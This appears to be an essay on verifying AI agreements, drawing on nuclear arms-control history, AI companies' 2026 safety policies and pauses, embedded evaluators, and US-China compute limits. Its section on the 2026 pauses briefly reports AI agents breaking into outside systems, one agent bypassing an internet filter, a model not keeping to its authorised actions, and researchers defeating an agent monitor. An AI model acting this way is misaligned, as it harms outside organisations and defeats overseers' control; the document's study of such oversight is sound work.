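Satellites were less useful for tracking intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on trucks and could move at night. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and sensitive factories. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987, which banned these missiles, the Americans proposed inspections at a single missile factory in each country. A sensor at the gate could detect whether a missile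 leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both governments accepted the risk.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads. Satellites can't detect warheads inside a missile, so negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, so 154 of them counted as 1,540 toward the limit. Inspectors could pick a missile and check that it carried no more than its assigned number.

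Each government had to hand over lists of its missiles, launchers and bases, with their locations and technical details, and report when they moved. It also had to share the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, but it could keep the design of its warheads secret. The counting rules were deliberately rough. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even though it could carry many more.

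These arrangements depended on both governments continuing to want them. The INF treaty has since been abandoned, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, a successor to START (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*).

### The price of being inspected

Most arms races never produce agreements like these. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because the inspectors would also learn how to defeat them. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

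In their model, one state may try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs it k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Success brings the cheater a gain of G, but either success or detection ends the deal, which costs the cheater up to S. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

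A state has to watch its rival more closely if the rival can build a weapon faster. For example, when S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1, inspectors need to catch only 17 per cent of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, but 79 per cent if the chance is 30 per cent.

A state also takes a risk by letting itself be watched closely, because beyond some point the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or outbuild its rival than keep the deal. If that point came at a detection rate of 50 per cent, the two states could limit the slower weapon in this example but not the faster one.

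Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how guarding other secrets from inspectors can make an innocent state look guilty. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

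Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its army and air force, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want other countries to know. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The other state would see a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This assumes the agreement hasn't made that state slower to respond, which may be untrue of an AI developer that has lost staff or sold chips during a pause.

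Earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because the monitoring that would satisfy them would reveal too much. The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban suggest that politics also matters in its own right. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

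### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, asking whether outsiders can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and that closer inspection exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used.

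| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits were relatively easy to check. | Warships and aircraft: states relied on spying or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections. | Biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, cyber weapons: almost no agreements. |

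They call the bottom right-hand corner the dead zone. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove it wasn't a weapon.

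### What inspectors could count in AI

The equipment used to build advanced AI is fairly easy to find, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that come from a small number of suppliers and need large buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. But no one can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a new system, serving customers or working for an intelligence agency. Daley warns that an inspector who tried to find out might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and how a leading AI company organises its most valuable work.

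Algorithms are much harder to monitor. A better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, so a training run within an agreed limit could produce a system the limit was meant to prevent. Some systems also become more capable, without more training, when they spend longer computing an answer.

Developers worried about rivals cutting corners most want to know how good those rivals' safety work is, but this may be the hardest thing to check. An inspector could confirm that a company ran certain tests or waited six weeks before releasing a system. But honest experts may disagree about whether those tests would have caught a dangerous fault, and the company may not know either. By contrast, two governments counting SS-18 nuclear missiles should get the same number. An AI agreement would probably have to limit something countable, such as computing power, and would do little to regulate how carefully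 developers used it.

Better technology won't necessarily make inspections more acceptable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as AI and small satellites can improve espionage as well as monitoring. Daley describes a possible vicious circle in which a government shares less data because it fears what others could infer from it, and its rival then demands more access to settle the remaining doubts.

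In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's other forces, but inspecting a technology as entangled as AI would reveal more. They suggest that leading states and companies should instead make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware. The move to silos shows that such choices can make a difference. But separating military from civilian AI wouldn't show whether a company had skipped safety tests on a civilian system.

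### Is AI enough like these weapons?

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente based on AI arms control. Daley uses the same history more cautiously, noting that some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If the leader in AI expected a lasting monopoly, it would have no such reason to hold back, and even agreeing to warn its rival in advance could make it lose that monopoly.

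Placing AI in the dead zone may also be too pessimistic. Vaynman and Volpe assess the technology as a whole, but an agreement could cover only the largest training runs. These share some features with uranium enrichment plants, which are also large, expensive and hard to classify as civilian or military from the outside, yet states let inspectors into them. The comparison is imperfect because data centres can also run a country's search engines and office software, but a huge data centre is still much easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax.

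AI agreements would also need the cooperation of private companies, which have their own secrets to protect. Inspectors would have to work quickly, because an AI system can be copied as soon as it has been trained. Missiles take years to build and deploy in large numbers, so a government that discovers cheating usually has time to respond. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons was signed. With AI, even a delay of a few months could be too long if the cheating developer had already finished its system.

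## AI companies' safety promises and pauses, 2023–2026

No treaty limits how fast AI companies develop their systems. Since 2023 several companies have published their own rules for handling dangerous AI, but they are free to rewrite them. By 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each made some of these promises depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, when nothing obliged their rivals to do the same. The pauses followed faults in the companies' own systems, and most were short or narrow, so they are weak evidence that a company would hold back for long while its competitors continued.

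### Why companies may do too little safety work

Drug companies profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, attribute this largely to regulators, courts and customers, who make carelessness expensive. They thought these pressures were weaker on AI companies. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster whose damages would far exceed that amount.

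Competition weakens the incentives for safety further if being first is an advantage. An early company can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and it can secure scarce chips and researchers. But Askell and colleagues point out that in other industries latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to hurry.

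The paper lists five things that make cooperation easier: trust that others will cooperate, and the four changes in payoffs that Jervis also identified. Liability for accidents, for example, makes racing less rewarding, whether one company races or all of them do. Shared safety research reduces the time a company loses by being careful alone. The paper agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that close rivals are more tempted to cut safety.

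Askell and colleagues also looked at industries that police themselves. American nuclear power operators have an institute that inspects their plants and spreads good practice. Most observers consider the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, less successful. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute works with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

An AI company may struggle to tell whether a rival has broken a safety agreement. The agreement might require "adequate" testing without saying how much is adequate, and a company could fall short without meaning to.

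In 2018, OpenAI had already promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to building AGI first. This promise made OpenAI's restraint depend on a rival's good conduct. Later promises also allowed for a rival that behaved badly.

### Promises with an exit

In 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safeguards for each level of AI capability. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready in time, regardless of what anyone else was doing.

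On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

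An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors:

- If it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
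- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" systems, which roughly means ones that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or that had helped to double the pace of AI progress. More importantly, the promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a company would lose the most by stopping alone. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

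On paper, Anthropic describes itself as a player in a trust dilemma, willing to show restraint if the others do, but it requires strong evidence of their restraint. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and is 90 per cent sure that each of them is careful. If these chances are independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure that all four are careful, just below the two-thirds threshold in the first example of a trust dilemma.

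When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework's requirements include not releasing a system with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but in August, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that a rewrite was coming.

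The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The difference between OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's matters most when companies know little about each other. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it sees a rival behaving badly, and a product release is easy to see. In a close race, Anthropic promises to delay only if it sees that all its rivals are behaving well, which is much harder to establish. If the companies could not observe each other at all, OpenAI would still have to keep its requirements, but Anthropic would not have to delay. However, a single careless competitor is enough to give OpenAI an excuse not to keep its requirements.

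Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable for any one company, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and the others pressed ahead, had not yet arisen, but it thought this likely and was preparing for it.

Rivals also have little reason to rely on any of these texts for long. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were only clarifications, but a promise that the company can revise within weeks does little to solve the commitment problem Fearon described.

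### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.) On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training through rewards) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

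On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused some internal testing, and imposed new requirements on the organisations that ran the tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It later resumed the outside tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

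OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, but the Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

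A few days later, Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### Why the companies could afford to stop

These pauses seem hard to explain if the race is a simple prisoner's dilemma, since two leading companies gave up time without getting a promise from anyone. There are several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

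Incidents came before nearly all the pauses, so they are the most obvious cause. They also changed the companies' incentives in a way that general warnings about AI don't. As the first example of a shared disaster showed, a developer has a selfish reason to hold back only to the extent that racing would harm the developer itself. A system that attacks other companies harms its maker directly, through lost customers, lawsuits and angry governments. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI shelved it over a fault found in the company's own tests. But that decision followed a summer of bad publicity, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have done the same a year earlier.

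A comfortable lead is a less convincing explanation for the pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused and can't both have been comfortably ahead of each other. The AI Futures Project had estimated that the top American companies were no more than two months apart at the end of 2025. A complete two-week stop would have used up a quarter of even a two-month lead. Either company may have privately thought it was further ahead, but neither has published anything that would let outsiders check.

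Legal exposure probably contributed to the pauses, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents that created it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents the company's safety practices for California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, so OpenAI could now face legal consequences for breaking its own rules. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, that he said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers may have expected one like it.

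The companies also gave up less in these pauses than developers do by pausing in the formal models. In August OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, but its staff could still do other work. Anthropic stopped certain tests and its riskier training. OpenAI lost some sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company can still learn from a system it doesn't release. The September pause is a better test of how much a company will sacrifice, because it was broad and had no fixed end.

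These events suggest that companies will pause when they can see a fault in their own system and expect to fix it fairly soon. This is some evidence against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. It doesn't show that a company would pause because AI in general was becoming too dangerous, with no specific fault to fix and no restart date. A pause of several months, before any accident and while a close competitor kept releasing new systems, would be stronger evidence.

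Other companies also had to take OpenAI's and Anthropic's word that they had paused training. Giving up training time is a costly signal only if rivals can verify the pause.

### Six outsiders inside Anthropic

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that prompted Fudenberg and Koh's paper. He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

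On 15 October, Anthropic kept its promise, at least in outline, by letting in six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how the company designs its models.

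METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require the removal of information in a few narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators with less access work under different terms. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

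The arrangement resembles the sensor at the gate of the Soviet missile factory, which let inspectors check one thing without learning the design of other missiles. Anthropic doesn't want to publish details of its computing power or training methods, because competitors or criminals could use them. It can instead show them to METR, which can publish its conclusions. This partly solves the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspectors can learn too much. It works only if rivals trust METR and METR keeps the secrets.

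Outside review had already produced some public information by then. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research. It followed this with an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. In October and November, METR reviewed two parts of the company's next risk report.

Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison worked against the company. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people with an employee's access would also have an employee's large volume of documents to read, and he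 expected them to spend most of their time keeping up.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a defined task.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
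- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

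Critics said OpenAI's new safety program offered much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation.

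Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four organisations but notes that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. OpenAI replied to such complaints that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that the evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,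 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Even narrow access can reveal problems. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that they had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses.

### What a rival could learn

Two other steps revealed less about the companies' intentions. Employees of AI companies supported a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presented its November scheme as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

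| Step | What a rival could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Whether staff are willing to speak up about the pace of development | What their managers intend to do |
| Amodei's essay and Altman's reply | That both leaders say they favour pacing | Whether either would keep to a slower pace |
| METR at Anthropic | An outside view of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Model designs, and whatever six people had no time to examine |
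| Evaluators at OpenAI | Findings on a few specific questions | Whether OpenAI keeps its wider promises, and what Transluce finds in models that only OpenAI uses |
| White House accord | That six companies accept outside checks in principle | How strict the checks are, and how fast each company is moving |

None of these steps comes close to showing that a company is holding back. Even if an evaluator confirms that a model passed its tests, the company might be training the next one as fast as it can.

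The scope of an evaluation also limits how much trust it can create. In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI is keeping a safety promise. Evaluators check 40 per cent of the places where a breach could occur and would catch four out of five breaches there, or 32 per cent of all breaches. If they never raise a false alarm, a clean report should make the rival about 60 per cent sure that OpenAI is keeping its promise, which is below the two-thirds threshold in the first example. If they could check 75 per cent of the places, a clean report would make the rival 71 per cent sure, which is enough. Arguments about Slack and approved lists therefore matter to competitors as well as to the public.

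Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often have little time and limited access and information, so their results deserve less confidence. The European Union's code asks companies to provide "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose a standard way to describe levels of access, which a company could use to compare the scrutiny its rival accepted with its own.

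METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so in principle it could say whether they meet the same standard without revealing either company's secrets to the other, but it currently asks different questions at each. Its findings also couldn't trigger Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, because that promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

### Who gains from a slower race

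Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic about slowing down. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he had implied the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and had pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. This is consistent with signing the White House accord, which doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. But a company that decides for itself when to wait gives its rivals no assurance that it will wait next time. If Meta stayed outside an agreement on pace, the others would have to decide whether they could tolerate a competitor with no limit.

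Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from newcomers. Amodei had argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He favours compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models. He says Anthropic has tried to spare smaller companies, and points to state laws that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds protect them from the cost of complying.

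*Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by saanyaojha, points out in Amodei's defence that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Companies that are behind also have selfish reasons to want rules, as the requests from OpenBrain's competitors in AI 2027 illustrate. But Amodei kept his view when Anthropic's place in the race changed, which makes it less likely that he was only trying to hold back whoever was in front. This doesn't answer the start-ups' objection, because they were smaller than Anthropic all along.

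Competition law makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war is also a collective action problem, since the companies would all earn more if they stopped. Customers benefit because the companies can't stop. If competitors agree to delay releases, they might be protecting the public or their profits, and a court could have trouble telling which.

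Sharing safety research is easier to defend, as long as the companies keep competing on their products. Outside evaluators may also help, since each company could respond to published findings without making a deal with its rivals. However, the coordinated pace that Amodei proposed looks much more like an agreement to restrict supply. American companies that wanted to coordinate their pace would probably need government permission or a law that applied to all of them, including Meta.

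## A limit on computing power between the United States and China: could checks make cheating not pay?

A law that slowed every American AI company would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. An agreement between the two governments could bind both, and most proposals for one would limit computing power, because chips are much easier to count than safety work. Neither government has proposed such a limit. If they agreed to one, it would last only as long as each expected to lose more by cheating than it gained.

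### What the two governments have agreed so far

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he would rather not work with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

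The same summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

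Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips and China threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). After the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed AI should never launch major military actions by itself (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentions this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations".

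The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

China's Foreign Ministry has praised the dialogue and wants the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI. Chinese experts who advise on AI policy have been less enthusiastic about slowing development. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, answered the American companies' calls for a slowdown by saying that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set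 the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. The panel was more open to cooperation on safety than to a slowdown. Gong wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

### Would China sign in order to cheat?

American opponents of a deal often argue that China would sign it, carry on in secret, and overtake a United States that kept its word. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can behave this way. At least some Chinese developers also see themselves as racing. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that when Elon Musk predicted a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang Jie, head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

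Others think the race is largely an American narrative. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help start one.

Public statements from the autumn of 2026 fit this second view a little better. Bessent said "we must stay ahead", and Trump repeatedly described AI as something one country wins. Gao and the Foreign Ministry talked about economic development and global governance. But a government that secretly meant to race would also have good reason to talk like that.

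How much China would gain by cheating depends on which of the two views is right. A government that wanted superintelligence for military dominance would gain enormously from a successful secret programme, whereas one that mainly wanted AI in its factories and hospitals would gain much less and could lose valuable trade. China faces the same uncertainty about the United States, whose leaders say openly that they intend to win.

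### How likely detection has to be

Let G be what a country gains by cheating if nobody finds out in time, and L what it loses if the other side catches it, both measured against keeping the agreement. If d is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. It doesn't pay as long as

d ≥ G / (G + L).

If G is 3 and L is 1, inspectors need to catch at least 75 per cent of attempts. At 70 per cent, a cheat could still expect to gain 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. If L stays at 1, the threshold rises to 90 per cent when G is 9 and 99 per cent when G is 99.

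Deterring cheating in a winner-takes-all race therefore requires near-certain detection. G includes everything the winner could take, but L is limited, because a country caught cheating often just returns to the race it would have been in without the agreement, perhaps with some sanctions. Punishment also has to come before the cheating succeeds, because a country with a decisive advantage could ignore any penalty it had agreed to.

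Several imperfect checks can together catch most cheating. Three independent methods that each catch half of all attempts would together catch 87.5 per cent, and a fourth would raise that to 94 per cent. But the methods might not be independent, since a data centre built underground with its own power station could escape both satellites and electricity records.

Stricter checks can also produce more false alarms. If an honest country has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly accused each year, it has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without an accusation. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would probably not last long, even if nobody cheated.

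The governments could instead make G smaller or L larger. With G at 9, raising L from 1 to 9 would lower the threshold from 90 to 50 per cent. Making a secret programme too slow to win would reduce G.

### Four ways to check

An appendix to AI 2027 describes four ways to verify a deal that stops or slows AI development. The simplest is to rely on **intelligence agencies**. Each country promises not to do certain things and uses its spies to check whether the other is doing them. Large data centres are hard to hide, but no agency could be certain it had found them all.

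Another option is to **switch off the chips**. Both countries declare their data centres and shut them down, and inspectors confirm that the machines are off. This is easy to check but very disruptive, because by mid-2027 in the scenario hundreds of millions of people rely on AI at work or at home. Its great advantage is that a little cheating doesn't matter much. If a country shuts down 95 per cent of its compute and keeps 5 per cent in a hidden cluster, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the hidden research to run at roughly 5 per cent of its former speed, so that a year's progress would take about 20 years.

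This makes imperfect detection much more tolerable, because the hidden cluster probably wouldn't win even if nobody found it. But the cluster might be faster than the example suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. If that is right, 5 per cent of the compute gives 22 per cent of the speed, and a year's progress takes about four and a half years. The timing of the shutdown also matters. By September 2027 in the scenario, when AI has made OpenBrain's research 50 times as fast, a hidden cluster working at 5 per cent of that speed would still be two and a half times as fast as human researchers.

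The hidden share could also be larger than 5 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's supply of AI compute, according to Mint. China could declare them, but only by admitting to the smuggling. Five per cent is also a much larger amount of compute on the American side. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, according to an estimate cited in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. If the American companies hid 5 per cent of their compute, the hidden amount would equal 80 per cent of the Chinese companies' total.

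A less drastic option is to let the chips keep running but have inspectors install devices that measure their power use and the amount of data passing between them. Training a frontier system usually needs much faster communication between machines than answering customers' questions does, so the devices could detect training or limit the connections to prevent it. The chips could also report their location, so that nobody could move them to a secret site. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this technology immature but think a serious effort could probably solve the main problems.

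Some of the technology needed to check such a limit already exists. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. But this technology is meant to prevent smuggling, and China would hardly trust an American company's tracker to check compliance with a treaty. Training may also be getting harder to tell from ordinary use, because a system that learns by trial and error spends much of its training generating answers, as it does for customers.

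The last and most speculative of the four options is **lie detection**. Research on reading the internal workings of AI systems might lead to reliable lie detectors for people, and each country could then ask the other's leaders whether they were hiding any data centres. Both sides would have to trust the device, and leaders could pass the test while their country cheated if their own officials had deceived them, as Soviet officers deceived Gorbachev.

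### Why the warning time shrinks as chips accumulate

A check that works at the start of a pause may be too slow two years later. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. The follower then considers restarting in secret.

If the trailing country restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it starts from the same level of AI with four times the compute, so it needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' systems hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

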